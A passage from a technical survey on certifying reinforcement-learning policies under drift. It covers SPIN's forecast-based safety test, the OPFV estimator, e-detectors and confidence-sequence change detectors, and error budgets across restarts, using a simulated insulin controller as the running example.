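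For each past episode $i$, SPIN uses importance sampling to compute $Y_i$, an estimate of what the candidate would have cost. It multiplies each cost within the episode only by the ratios of the actions taken up to that point. If three doses each have a ratio of 2, the costs after breakfast, lunch and dinner get weights of 2, 4 and 8. Weighting the whole day at once would give all three costs a weight of 8, so weighting them separately is less noisy, and it is still unbiased.

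SPIN then fits a curve to $Y_1,\dots,Y_t$ by least squares. The curve is a constant plus $d$ pairs of waves, $\sin(2\pi mx)$ and $\cos(2\pi mx)$ for $m=1,\dots,d$, where $x$ is time as a fraction of the longest period. This set of waves is a Fourier basis. The forecast is the value of the curve at $t+h$, which can be written as

$$\hat J_{t+h}(\pi)=\sum_{i=1}^{t}a_iY_i ,$$

with weights $a_i$ that depend only on the dates and the basis. The longest period matters a great deal. If the operator sets it to the length of the log, the curve simply starts again from the beginning, and the forecast for tomorrow is the fitted value for the first day.

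A single log gives a single forecast, so SPIN needs another way to find out how much the forecast could vary by chance. It uses the wild bootstrap, a method from econometrics. For each episode, the algorithm takes the difference between $Y_i$ and the curve, keeps or flips its sign with equal probability, and adds the result back to the curve. It fits a new curve to these artificial estimates, makes a new forecast, and repeats the process 500 times. Each time it computes

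$$T^*=\frac{\hat J^*_{t+h}-\hat J_{t+h}}{\hat s^*},$$

where $\hat s^*$ is the forecast's standard error, recalculated from the artificial data. If $T^*_\alpha$ is the value that a share $\alpha$ of the results fall below, the upper bound on cost at error level $\alpha$ is $\hat J_{t+h}-\hat s\,T^*_\alpha$. ($T^*_\alpha$ is negative for small $\alpha$, so the bound lies above the forecast.)

Flipping the signs of the errors keeps each one's date and size, which matters because some episodes are much noisier than others, depending on which policy collected them. More common bootstraps either shuffle the errors between dates, which assumes equal noise throughout, or resample blocks of time, which assumes a fixed environment.

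The existing policy's future cost is also uncertain, so SPIN computes an upper bound on the candidate's cost and a lower bound on the existing policy's cost, each at error level $\delta_k/2$. The candidate replaces the existing policy only if its upper bound is below the existing policy's lower bound. A test against a fixed limit $c$ would need only the candidate's bound and could use all of $\delta_k$ for it. The printed pseudocode is stricter than the description because it passes $\delta_k/2$ to a routine that halves it again, so a test intended to have 5% error has a nominal error of 2.5%.

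If a policy will run for several episodes before the next update, SPIN forecasts its average performance over those episodes. Because the test uses this average, it can pass a policy that starts well but becomes unsafe before the next update.

The candidate search uses a separate part of the log to find the policy whose forecast has the best confidence bound. It also favours policies that keep some randomness in their choices, because importance sampling on data from a nearly deterministic policy would give little information about the next candidate.

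### Results in two simulators

Chandak and colleagues tested SPIN on their simulated shop with seasonal drift, where the policy recommends products, and on a diabetes simulator. In the diabetes simulator, a policy sets the insulin dose before a meal as

$$\text{dose}=\frac{\text{blood glucose}-\text{target}}{CF}+\frac{\text{meal size}}{CR},$$

and learning means adjusting $CF$ and $CR$. The patient's insulin sensitivity and other bodily parameters swing back and forth between two known configurations. Since the simulator feeds them into nonlinear equations, no policy's performance follows a Fourier curve exactly. In both simulators the initial policy suits the starting conditions, as a doctor's first prescription would.

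Drift speeds ran from 0 (no drift) to 3, and the target error was 5%. For each speed, simulator and algorithm, the experiment used 1,000 hyperparameter settings, with ten trials per setting on the recommender and one on the slower diabetes simulator. Chandak and colleagues averaged the results over all the settings because a user wouldn't know which was best. Some settings used too few waves to follow the true trend.

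The comparison method also has a safety test, but that test compares average performance over the whole log. The table gives the recommender results. Gain is the normalised improvement over the safe policy, and violations are the percentage of cases in which the system ran a policy worse than the safe one.

| Method | Gain at speeds 0, 1, 2, 3 | Violations (%) at speeds 0, 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
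| SPIN, half the data for search | .62, .28, .21, .18 | 0.0, 4.7, 6.4, 6.6 |
| SPIN, three quarters for search | .56, .22, .17, .14 | 0.0, 3.6, 5.1, 5.4 |
| SPIN, a quarter for search | .48, .29, .21, .19 | 0.0, 4.6, 6.5, 7.0 |
| Safety test that ignores drift | .85, .12, .07, .07 | 0.0, 19.8, 15.3, 11.9 |
| Forecast without a safety test | .73, .22, .16, .19 | 9.4, 37.6, 40.2, 38.6 |

SPIN was far safer than the other method under drift and gained more than twice as much. In the fixed environment it gained less, 0.62 against 0.85, because it had to estimate a curve when a constant would have been enough. On the diabetes simulator the two methods gained about the same, but only SPIN kept its violations near the target.

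At speeds 2 and 3, SPIN's usual version exceeded 5%. Each figure comes from 10,000 trials, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The curves that couldn't follow the trend probably contributed, and bootstrap intervals don't guarantee coverage in finite samples.

The last row shows the results of forecasting without a safety test, which a reviewer asked about in a report published by NeurIPS, the conference that accepted the paper. Under drift, this method ran worse policies almost 40% of the time, and at speeds 1 and 2 it gained less than SPIN. Without a check on separate data, a search that uses a forecast can choose a bad policy as easily as one that uses an average.

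### Why slow drift did more harm

The test that ignores drift failed most often at the lowest nonzero speed. Chandak and colleagues' explanation is that fast drift makes the estimates noisier and the test more cautious.

Averaging probably contributes as well. Suppose a candidate's cost is 0.10 below the existing policy's at the best point of a 360-day cycle and 0.10 above it half a cycle later. A 90-day log centred on the best point shows an average advantage of 0.09. The candidate becomes the worse policy 45 days after the log ends and remains so for 180 days. For the first 135 of those days, its average cost over the whole growing log is still lower than the existing policy's. If the cycle takes 30 days instead, the same 90-day log contains three full cycles, so the average advantage is zero and gives no basis for approving the candidate.

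An operator therefore can't skip the correction just because drift is slow. But the ranking of drift speeds may not hold for other kinds of drift, since conditions moved back and forth in both simulators. When costs rise steadily, the changes don't average out, and a faster rise leaves the pooled average further below the current cost.

### What the theorem leaves open

SPIN's theorem states that the interval's coverage approaches its nominal level as the number of episodes goes to infinity. It requires independent episodes, logged policies that give every action at least some minimum probability, and performance that follows the assumed curve apart from independent noise. It doesn't give an error bound for any finite log.

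The precision of a seasonal forecast depends on how much of the cycle the log covers, so the number of episodes alone can be misleading. For a curve with one pair of waves and a yearly cycle, a log of three whole years (1,095 days) gives a forecast as precise as an average of 365 days. With a log of half a cycle, about 180 days, a forecast three months ahead is only as precise as an average of 6 days. For seasonal drift, an operator should want at least one full cycle of data, and more than one to check that the cycle repeats.

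The bootstrap can also fail badly when importance sampling produces rare, large values. Theocharous and colleagues tested lower confidence bounds on data with a heavy upper tail, using 20 to 2,000 observations and 100,000 trials. A bound from a concentration inequality never failed, while a bound from a standard bootstrap for averages (not the wild bootstrap) failed close to the intended 5% of the time. They still call bootstrap bounds only "semi-safe" because the error rate can exceed the stated level.

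Their experiment suits rewards, which need a lower bound. A limit on cost needs an upper bound, for which the rare values are a bigger problem. The earlier candidate's doses all match the logged ones on one day in eight, and those days have a weight of 8. Suppose this candidate causes hypoglycemia on 10% of days and the whole cost falls at the end of the day. Then one logged day in 80 has a weighted cost of 8, and the rest have 0. A log of 100 days has a 28% chance of containing no such day. In that case every $Y_i$ is zero, the curve fits perfectly, flipping the signs of the residuals changes nothing, and the upper bound on cost is zero. As with clipped weights, the remedy is to forecast $1-\text{cost}$ and use its lower bound. About eleven of the 100 days then have a value of 8, and the interval is appropriately wide.

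Jumps violate the assumption. For example, the patient's candidate policy had an expected cost of 0.10 for 900 days and 0.30 for the last 100. A straight line fitted to this log gives an average forecast of 0.174 for the next day, which is closer to 0.30 than the pooled average of 0.12 but still under the limit of 0.20. With a normal approximation and a nominal error of 5%, the unsafe policy passes about 30% of the time. Chandak and colleagues suggest checking the fit of the curve before using the method, but this check can reveal only jumps already in the log.

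### What a lifetime version would need

SPIN's 5% applies to each update. The violation rates in the table measure how often the running policy was unsafe, averaged over time. A lifetime failure bound limits the share of runs with at least one unsafe policy, which can't be lower than these rates and may be much higher.

Dividing the error budget among updates moves the cutoffs further into the tails of the bootstrap distribution. If each update gets 5%, split equally between the two bounds, 12 or 13 of the 500 repetitions lie beyond each cutoff. If twenty updates share the 5%, each bound gets 0.125%, and on average fewer than one repetition lies beyond its cutoff. The operator can estimate the cutoff as well as before by running 10,000 repetitions, which only takes more computing time.

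More repetitions don't make the bootstrap distribution accurate in the tail. In the example with a weight of 8, a log of 1,000 days and a bound based on the normal distribution, the actual error is about 7% when the nominal error is 5%, and about 1.4% when the nominal error is 0.25%, which is more than five times the stated level. An operator who divides a 5% error budget among twenty such tests therefore gets a total error far above 5%.

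In *To how many simultaneous hypothesis tests can normal, Student's t or bootstrap calibration be applied?*, Fan, Hall and Yao studied this problem for genetic data, where thousands of tests share one error budget. Let $K$ be the number of tests and $n$ the number of observations in each. If the cutoffs come from the normal or Student's t distribution, the total error stays accurate as long as $\ln K$ grows more slowly than $n^{1/3}$. With an ordinary bootstrap, $\ln K$ can grow almost as fast as $n^{1/2}$. The budget calculation uses the union bound, so it also covers tests on overlapping data. These rates describe large samples and don't give a maximum number of updates for a given log.

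The choice of distribution can change tail probabilities enormously. In an example from Fan and colleagues, a t-statistic of 6.7 from six measurements has a p-value of about one in a thousand under Student's t distribution and about two in a hundred billion under the normal distribution.

The result for the ordinary bootstrap doesn't carry over to SPIN because it assumes identically distributed, bounded errors and resampling with replacement, which reproduces the skewness of the data. The coin tosses in SPIN's wild bootstrap make the artificial errors symmetric, even when the real errors are strongly skewed, as importance-weighted costs are.

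A lifetime version also needs test episodes that are independent of the candidate policy being tested. SPIN adds new test episodes to the old ones and reuses them all in each later test. The result of one test determines which policy collects the next data, and those data shape the next candidate, so later candidates depend on the old test episodes. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge this and argue from their simulations that the resulting error can be negligible next to the error from ignoring drift, but a lifetime bound can't rely on that argument.

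Using only the episodes since the last test would restore independence, but it is hard to estimate a trend from a short recent stretch. With twenty planned tests, the operator could instead divide the test episodes among them in advance, giving each test a different set made up of every twentieth episode. Each test would then draw on the whole history, but its intervals would be about 4.5 times as wide because it would use only a twentieth of the episodes.

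The bootstrap itself is replaceable. Since the forecast is a weighted sum of independent estimates, Hoeffding's inequality applies to it at any sample size. Suppose each $Y_i$ lies between 0 and $M$, and the true cost stays within a distance $b$ of some curve from the chosen family, both in the log and on the target day. The candidate then passes if

$$\sum_i a_iY_i+M\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta_k)\sum_i a_i^2}{2}}+b\Big(1+\sum_i|a_i|\Big)\le c .$$

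The last term allows for a curve that is only approximately right. The operator has to justify $b$, like $v$, from outside knowledge. When a straight line is used to forecast the next episode, $\sum_i a_i^2$ is about $4/n$ and $\sum_i|a_i|$ is about $5/3$. With $M=1$, $n=1{,}000$ and $\delta_k=0.25\%$, the allowance for chance is 0.11, and $b=0.02$ adds 0.05.

The forecast's total of 0.16 is worse than the 0.10 that the best window needs at the same error level if $v=0.0001$. With 10,000 episodes, the forecast's total falls to 0.09, which is slightly better than the window's. Forecasting therefore helps in a strict lifetime guarantee only when the log is long and the operator has good reason to trust the shape of the curve. An operator without such a reason can still use forecasts to search for candidates and then certify them with a windowed test. A poor forecast then wastes a test but doesn't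 weaken the guarantee.

### Forecasting from dates that recur

A different approach is to assume that certain kinds of day resemble each other. To predict next Sunday, one can look at past Sundays. Shimizu, Narita and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity*, turn this into an estimator called OPFV, for settings in which each episode is one decision. The operator first sorts dates into categories $g(t)$, such as days of the week, months or holidays. For a future date $t'$, the estimate in terms of cost is

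$$\hat J_{t'}(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\frac{\mathbf 1\{g(t_i)=g(t')\}}{p}\,w_i\big(X_i-m(s_i,t_i,a_i)\big)+\sum_a\pi(a\mid s_i)\,m(s_i,t',a)\Big].$$

Here $p$ is the share of logged decisions in the target's category, $w_i$ the importance weight, $X_i$ the observed cost, and $m$ a model that predicts cost from the situation, date and action. The estimator corrects the model's prediction for the target date using the model's errors on past dates of the same category. Unlike a smooth curve, this handles abrupt changes that recur, such as the one between Friday and Saturday.

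The estimate is biased to the extent that costs differ between dates in the same category in ways the model misses. Finer categories reduce this bias but increase the variance, because fewer decisions match. Shimizu and colleagues choose the categories from the data by minimising an estimate of squared bias plus variance. In a safety test, that choice would have to use only the search data.

In simulations, OPFV used a log from one year to predict policy values in eight seasons of the next. It was more accurate than estimators that ignore drift and than Prognosticator, an earlier method that fits a time trend to past estimates, as SPIN does, but gives no intervals. This held for logs of 500 to 4,000 decisions. When the seasons explained little of the reward, all the methods were about equally accurate.

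The simulated seasons recurred, which gave OPFV an advantage that a real operator can't take for granted. A one-year log contains each season only once, so an operator can't tell from it whether seasons repeat. A lasting trend is also a problem for the random forest that the simulations used as the model $m$, because its predictions stay constant beyond the last date in its training data.

Shimizu and colleagues also used OPFV to learn video recommendation policies from a month of logs from the app Kuaishou, and estimated how those policies would do in the following month, measured by watch time divided by video length. OPFV's policies scored 1.60 with days of the week as categories and 1.67 with categories chosen from the data. A method that predicts rewards and ignores drift scored 1.48, and Prognosticator scored 1.39. But across ten runs, the standard deviations were 0.63 for the best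 version of OPFV and 0.31 for the reward predictor. If the runs were independent, the difference of 0.19 between those two is less than one standard error, so chance could easily explain it.

OPFV's analysis covers bias, variance and mean squared error, and its experiments measure accuracy but not how often an interval contains the true value. A certificate needs an upper bound, and a variance estimate can't provide one while the bias is unknown. An operator could build a bound by assuming a limit on how much a policy's expected cost can change between matching dates, such as successive Sundays. For a policy already in use, with 1,000 logged days of which 143 are Sundays, Hoeffding's half-width at an error level of 5% is 0.10 for Sundays alone and 0.039 for all days together. To certify all seven days of the week at once, the operator has to divide the error level by seven, which raises the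 half-width for Sundays to 0.13. The operator then has to add the allowance for change between past Sundays and the next one.

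## Detecting that the environment has changed

Drift limits, sliding windows and fitted trends fail when the environment changes abruptly, and so do the certificates based on them. A change detector monitors a data stream and raises an alarm when the distribution of the data seems to have changed. It can't prevent the first unsafe days after an abrupt change, because it needs bad outcomes as evidence, but it can limit how many more follow. After an alarm, the operator has to restart the tests and decide what the system runs in the meantime. The protection depends on the detection delay, the time from the change to the alarm, which can exceed a year for a controller with one episode a day.

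### Starting a new e-process every day

Suppose the insulin controller is running a certified policy, and the operator wants an alarm if the policy's expected cost rises above 0.20. The operator can use an e-process, which tracks the money of a gambler who bets on such a rise. Each day multiplies the gambler's money by $1+0.625\,(\text{cost}-0.20)$, which is 1.5 after a day with hypoglycemia and 0.875 after a day without. As long as the expected cost is at most 0.20, none of these bets has a positive expected profit.

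A single e-process that starts on the first day is nearly useless for detecting a change. If the expected cost is 0.10 for 900 days, the gambler's money typically shrinks below $10^{-30}$ units. If the expected cost then jumps to 0.30, the gambler needs about seven years to get back to one unit.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2023), in *E-detectors*, solve this by starting a new e-process every day and adding them all up. The e-process that starts on the day of the jump has no losses to recover. If $L_n$ is the factor for day $n$, the total is

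$$M_n=L_n\,(M_{n-1}+1),\qquad M_0=0,$$

so the operator has to store only one number. The alarm goes off when $M_n$ first reaches a threshold $A$. With $A=100{,}000$, the e-process that starts on the day of the jump typically needs about 409 days to reach the threshold alone. The total usually gets there sooner, because the other e-processes contribute too. A jump to 0.50 would take about 85 days with the same bets.

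The total isn't itself an e-process, because a new unit of money comes in every day. It satisfies a weaker condition, which defines an e-detector. If no change has occurred, then for every stopping time $\tau$,

$$\mathbf{E}[M_\tau]\le\mathbf{E}[\tau].$$

In betting terms, a gambler who stakes one new unit a day without favourable odds can't expect to hold more than the total staked. Let $\tau$ be the time of the alarm and $M_\tau$ the amount the gambler holds then. This amount is at least $A$, so $A\le\mathbf{E}[M_\tau]\le\mathbf{E}[\tau]$. The average run length, the expected time to a false alarm, is therefore at least $A$.

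"No change" means only that each day's expected cost, given everything that came before, is at most 0.20. Within that limit, the expected cost may drift or jump in any way, and the days need not be independent. The best bet size depends on the expected cost after the change, which is unknown in advance, so we can average several e-detectors with different bet sizes. The average is also an e-detector. Ram and Ramdas (2026), in *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means*, use such an average for observations between 0 and 1 whose mean before the change is at most a known limit. They show that, as the required run length grows, no detector can have a shorter delay than theirs to first order.

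### Average run length and false-alarm probability

An average run length of 1,000 days doesn't mean 1,000 quiet days. The same argument, applied to the earlier of the alarm and day $m$, gives

$$\Pr(\text{false alarm within } m \text{ episodes})\le\frac mA .$$

With $A=1{,}000$, this bound allows a false-alarm probability of up to 36.5% in the first year. An operator who knows how long the system will run can solve the bound for $A$, which gives $A=m/\alpha$. For ten years of daily episodes and a false-alarm probability of 5%, $A$ is 73,000. The delay grows only with the logarithm of the threshold. In the example, raising $A$ from 1,000 to 100,000 lengthens the estimated delay from 245 days to 409.

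If the system has no planned end, $m/A$ eventually exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. The operator can then give the e-process that starts on day $j$ an initial stake of $\pi_j$ instead of 1, with all the stakes adding up to at most 1. The gambler now divides a single unit among all future starting days, so the weighted total is an e-process, and Ville's inequality applies:

$$\Pr\Big(\sum_{j\le n}\pi_j\Lambda^{(j)}_n\ge\frac1\alpha\ \text{ for some } n\Big)\le\alpha .$$

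Here $\Lambda^{(j)}_n$ is the value on day $n$ of the e-process that started on day $j$ with one unit. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, suggest stakes proportional to $1/\big(j(1+\ln j)^2\big)$, and halving this expression keeps the sum of the stakes below 1. The stake on day 901 is then about 9 millionths of a unit. To reach 20 units, the threshold for $\alpha=0.05$, it has to grow by a factor of 2.2 million, which takes about 518 days instead of 409. The stake is smaller for later changes, so the delay grows with the logarithm of the change date. Shin and colleagues point out that the worst-case average delay is therefore unlimited.

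### Detectors built from confidence sequences

Confidence sequences can detect a change without a limit such as 0.20. Under drift, the intervals in a sequence may end up with no value in common, which complicates estimation but is a useful sign that the environment has changed.

Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*, begin with a detector that uses one ordinary confidence sequence and raises an alarm when two of its intervals fail to overlap. This detector reacts slowly because each interval covers the average cost since the first day, so a long record of low costs dilutes the new ones. They therefore build a second sequence each day, running backwards from that day. Its first interval uses only the latest day, its second uses the last two days, and each later interval adds one earlier day. After a change, the backward intervals settle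 around the new cost while the forward ones are still near the old cost. The new detector raises an alarm when no value lies in all the forward and backward intervals.

Reversing the data typically requires independent episodes. *Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) removes this restriction by starting a new forward confidence sequence every day instead. The table compares these detectors with the e-detectors. For the confidence sequences, $\alpha$ is the error level of each sequence, and $T$ is the last episode before the change.

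| Detector | Guarantee on false alarms | How the delay depends on $T$ |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of e-processes | Average run length at least $A$ | No growth |
| Weighted sum of e-processes | Probability at most $\alpha$, for ever | Grows like $\ln T$ |
| One forward sequence | Probability at most $\alpha$, for ever | Grows roughly like $\sqrt T$ for late changes |
| Forward and backward sequences | Average run length at least $1/(2\alpha)-3/2$ | No growth |
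| New forward sequence every episode | Average run length at least $1/\alpha$ | No growth |

If only a rise in cost matters, the operator can use upper bounds for the forward sequence and lower bounds for the backward ones. The operator then raises an alarm only when a lower bound on the recent cost exceeds an upper bound on the old cost. The time at which the forward and backward intervals are furthest apart also gives an estimate of when the change happened, although Shekhar and Ramdas have no proof of its accuracy.

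### How long detection takes

Saha and Ramdas treat the case in which the operator knows neither the old cost nor the new one. For each possible constant cost $\theta$, they add up e-processes that test whether the cost has been $\theta$ all along. They then take the smallest of these sums, so the alarm goes off only when the evidence rules out every constant cost. To first order, the delay is

$$\frac{\ln A}{(\text{change})^2/(2\sigma^2)} ,$$

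where $\sigma$ measures the noise in a single episode. A value of 0.5 is large enough for any cost between 0 and 1.

With $A=100{,}000$ and $\sigma=0.5$, a rise of 0.1 takes about 576 episodes to detect, and a rise of 0.05 takes about 2,300. For the insulin controller, that means 19 months and more than six years. Pooling 100 similar patients gives an operator 100 episodes a day, which cuts the times to 6 and 23 days if the change affects all patients equally.

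These figures are asymptotic estimates, not guarantees for a particular system, and they assume that the record before the change is much longer than the delay. In one of Saha and Ramdas's simulations, the chance of a bad outcome rose from 0.3 to 0.5 after about 3,500 episodes. The formula gave a delay of 132 episodes, but the median delay was 314. Much of the gap arises because the detector also has to rule out a constant chance somewhere between 0.3 and 0.5, which is hard when the record before the change is short. Their correction for this raises the estimate to 245 episodes. For a rise of 0.1 after 10,000 episodes, a similar correction raises the estimate from 576 episodes to about 1,330.

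Less noisy costs shorten the delay. In another simulation, Saha and Ramdas started a single e-process at the change and treated the old mean, 0.3, as known. With a new mean of 0.5 and the same threshold, the median delay was 153 episodes when every outcome was 0 or 1, but only 28 when the outcomes clustered around 0.5. A graded cost, such as the number of minutes with low blood sugar, may therefore reveal a change sooner than a count of bad days.

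For a permanent limit on false alarms, $\ln A$ becomes $\ln(1/\alpha)$ plus a term that grows like $\ln T$. With $\alpha=0.05$ and the stakes used above, the estimate for a rise of 0.1 is about 880 episodes if the change comes after 10,000 episodes and about 1,010 if it comes after 100,000.

When the old cost is unknown, a permanent limit on the false-alarm probability also makes the *expected* delay infinite. Suppose the cost has been at its new, higher level since the first day. Nothing has changed, so with probability at least $1-\alpha$ the detector must never raise an alarm. Now suppose the change comes after 1,000 episodes. If both costs allow the same outcomes, the first 1,000 episodes may by chance look as if they came from the new environment, and the detector may then never raise an alarm. This has a positive probability, however small, so the expected delay is infinite. Saha and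 Ramdas therefore give delays that hold with high probability. The argument doesn't apply if the operator fixes the safe range beforehand, as with the limit of 0.20, because a constant cost of 0.30 then justifies an alarm.

The same problem makes early changes hard to find at all. If the environment changes after $T$ episodes, the chance that such a detector ever raises an alarm is at most

$$\frac{T\,D+\ln2}{\ln(1/\alpha)} ,$$

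where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how easily an observer could tell the old outcomes from the new ones. For a chance of hypoglycemia that jumps from 0.10 to 0.30, $D$ is 0.116. If the jump comes after ten days and $\alpha$ is 0.25%, the detector has at most a 31% chance of ever noticing.

### Watching costs instead of inputs

A detector could monitor any part of the log, including patients' ages, meal sizes or doses. Inputs are available immediately and in large numbers, but many shifts in them are harmless. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, call a shift benign if it leaves the model's expected loss within a stated tolerance, and harmful otherwise. Before deployment, they compute an upper bound on the model's loss from held-out data. After deployment, they compute a lower confidence sequence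 from labelled cases as they arrive, and raise an alarm when this lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance. The probability of ever raising an alarm for a benign shift is at most the chosen error level.

Their experiments show that the appearance of a shift is a poor predictor of harm. They trained a network on clean images of handwritten digits, then fed it either clean or distorted images in batches of 50, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. Over 50 runs, only moving the digits sideways or up and down was consistently harmful, although it looks like the mildest distortion to a human. In a second experiment, a model gave each photograph a set of possible labels, which was meant to omit the correct label at most 10% of the time. With a tolerance of 5 points, only the heaviest of three levels of fog was consistently harmful.

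A simulation with two classes varied the share of one class between 10% and 90%, using a classifier designed for a share of 25%. Harm increased with the size of the shift. Across 250 repetitions, tests whose bounds adapted to the variance of the losses detected harmful shifts more often than tests based on Hoeffding's inequality. When the share rose gradually from 25% to 85%, the test also consistently raised an alarm.

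Under drift, however, this test monitors the average loss since deployment. In the example of 900 good days at a loss of 0.10 followed by days at 0.30, the average stays below 0.20 for another 900 days, so a test with a limit of 0.20 would raise no alarm for at least that long. Podkopaev and Ramdas mention the standard remedy of starting a separate test at each time point, as e-detectors do.

A change in the mix of cases can raise the average cost without making the policy worse for anyone. If teenagers have always had a higher cost than adults, an influx of teenagers raises the clinic's average. This increase is harmful under a limit on average cost, but the operator may be able to reweight old data instead of discarding it. In loan-risk models, the mix of cases can similarly alter standard measures of how well a model separates good risks from bad ones, so the monitor in *Which Loans, Not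 How Many* (2026) tracks the relation between predicted and actual odds instead.

Monitoring costs within an episode can also speed up detection. *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg and Mannor, 2020) uses reference episodes to estimate the covariance matrix of the rewards at different steps, then weights the steps by its inverse so that noisy or redundant steps count less. The test can raise an alarm before an episode ends, and in simulated control tasks it was often far more powerful than standard tests. It limits the probability of a false alarm over a chosen number of episodes by resampling the reference episodes, so the limit is approximate. In a simulated running task, 300 reference episodes were enough for reasonable results, but they all had to come from the policy under observation, so each policy update makes them obsolete.

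### Monitoring across policy updates

An update changes the stream of costs even if the environment stays the same. Suppose the environment raises every policy's cost by 0.05 while an update lowers it by 0.05. A detector that looks for any change in the observed costs will miss the environmental change. If instead an update alone raises the cost from 0.10 to 0.15, the detector may raise an alarm although the environment hasn't changed.

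This is not a problem if the operator only wants to know whether the running policy is still within the limit. The e-detector for a cost of at most 0.20 requires each day's expected cost to stay within that limit, whichever policy is running, so it can continue through any number of updates. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach for classifiers that adapt to incoming data after deployment. It extends Podkopaev and Ramdas's test to the average loss of the whole sequence of models, each judged on the data it handled. An alarm soon after an update may concern the previous policy, because evidence against that policy carries over.

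The operator can test whether the *environment* has changed by starting a new detector at each update. This preserves the bound on false alarms over a fixed horizon. If update $k$ stays in use for $m_k$ episodes, its detector raises a false alarm with probability at most $m_k/A$, and these terms sum to $m/A$. But each restart discards the evidence gathered so far. With an update every 90 days, a rise of 0.1 multiplies the relevant e-process only about sixfold before the next restart, far short of 100,000. Frequent updates can therefore prevent a detector from finding a moderate change. Each new detector must also estimate the new policy's normal cost, so it is weakest just after an update.

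The second remedy is to monitor a fixed reference policy, such as the doctor's original prescription, by estimating its cost with importance sampling on data from the running policy. If every running policy sometimes takes the reference policy's actions, the expected value of these estimates depends only on the reference policy and the environment, so updating the running policy doesn't change it.

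But the estimates are noisy. In the earlier example of a running policy that picks one of two doses at random three times a day, only one day in eight matches a reference policy that always gives the same dose. Suppose the reference policy's cost rises from 0.10, which the operator knows, to 0.30. With $A=100{,}000$, an e-process that starts at the change would take about 75 days to detect it if the reference policy were running, and about 700 days with importance sampling.

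When there are many patients, running the reference policy on a small random share of them is usually quicker. If five of 100 patients follow the reference policy each day, the 75 episodes take 15 days.

### Changes that a detector misses

Slow drift can keep a policy unsafe for years before an alarm. Suppose the expected cost has just reached 0.20 and continues to rise by $v$ a day. If every bet is as good as possible and $\sigma=0.5$, the logarithm of the money grows on day $k$ by $(vk)^2/(2\sigma^2)$. It reaches $\ln A$ after about

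$$k=\left(\frac{6\sigma^2\ln A}{v^2}\right)^{1/3}$$

days. The table gives the results for $A=100{,}000$. Extra harm is the expected number of days with hypoglycemia before the alarm, beyond what a constant cost of 0.20 would have caused.

| Drift rate $v$ per day | Days above the limit before the alarm | Expected cost at the alarm | Extra harm (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 259 | 0.46 | 33 |
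| 0.0001 | 1,200 | 0.32 | 72 |
| 0.00001 | 5,570 | 0.26 | 155 |

The slowest drift does the most harm in total because it goes undetected for so long. A detector therefore cannot replace a drift limit and certificates that expire. It works best alongside them, because the drift limit accounts for slow changes and the detector is quickest at finding large jumps that exceed the limit.

Delayed outcomes postpone every alarm, so if a complication becomes known only after 60 days, the 85-day detection delay for a jump to 0.50 becomes 145 days. The operator should leave recent episodes out until their outcomes are final, because counting an unreported complication as zero makes the policy look safer than it is. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method accepts outcome labels that arrive late and in batches.

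Several works use proxies, early signals that stand in for the true outcome. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) considers them for risk decision systems, while Schirmer and colleagues use a classifier's own uncertainty as a proxy. Their method flags uncertain predictions and estimates a lower bound on the error rate. If it flags 30% of new cases, and 8% of the earlier labelled cases were flagged but correct, the error rate is at least 22%, apart from sampling error.

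This bound assumes that the share of new cases the proxy flags wrongly does not exceed the share it flagged wrongly before deployment plus the share of new errors that it misses. In tests on several data sets and types of shift, the method reliably detected harmful changes without false alarms. But the assumption protects only against false alarms, since even a proxy that flags nothing and misses every error satisfies it. If a model becomes confidently wrong, the detector raises no alarm, so the operator still needs true outcomes for at least some cases.

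Averages can hide harm to a subgroup. Suppose 10% of a clinic's patients are teenagers, and their expected cost rises from 0.10 to 0.50 while the adults' stays at 0.10. The overall average rises to 0.14, which is still below the alarm limit of a detector set at 0.20. By the first-order formula, a detector that tests for any change in the overall average needs about 3,600 episodes. One that monitors only the teenagers needs 36 of their episodes, or about 360 overall.

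Watching many groups creates more chances of a false alarm. The method in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) monitors many decision thresholds at once, and its guarantee holds over time for each threshold but not for all of them together. For e-detectors, the operator can average the totals of all the groups and keep the same $A$. With ten groups, a single group then needs a total ten times as large to trigger the alarm, which lengthens its delay by about 20%. This works only for groups that the operator thought of beforehand.

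Finally, the environment may change in a way that affects only policies that aren't running, such as a candidate that gives larger insulin doses than the cautious policy in use. The running policy's costs don't change, so the detector raises no alarm, but estimates of the candidate's cost from old data are now too low. The lack of an alarm therefore doesn't justify a longer window for testing a candidate or a later expiry date for a policy in reserve. To detect such changes, the operator has to monitor these policies' costs through importance sampling, which is noisy, or run the policies regularly on a small share of episodes.

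## Restarting the tests and dividing the error budget after a change

After an alarm, the operator withdraws the existing certificates, sets aside the data from before the change and tests again, which begins a new epoch. If the operator also restores the full error budget $\delta$, the guarantee covers each epoch on its own, and the chance of ever certifying an unsafe policy can grow with every restart.

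### A new budget in each epoch, or one for life

Suppose the operator divides a full error budget of $\delta$ among the tests in each epoch. The expected number of false certificates (passed tests for unsafe policies) is then at most $\delta$ per epoch, and at most $\delta$ times the expected number of epochs over the system's life. With $\delta=0.05$ and a restart every quarter, there are 40 epochs in ten years, so the expected number of false certificates is at most two. If errors in different epochs are independent, the chance of at least one false certificate can reach 87%.

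Epochs that begin with a false alarm count as well. Let $T$ be the number of episodes the system will run, and let the detector's threshold $A$ be larger than $T$. A detector of the kind described earlier raises a false alarm within $T$ episodes with probability at most $T/A$. The operator then starts a new detector, which has fewer than $T$ episodes left, so the probability of at least $i$ false alarms is at most $(T/A)^i$. Adding these probabilities gives

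$$\mathbf{E}[\text{false alarms}]\le\sum_{i\ge1}\Big(\frac TA\Big)^i=\frac{T/A}{1-T/A}.$$

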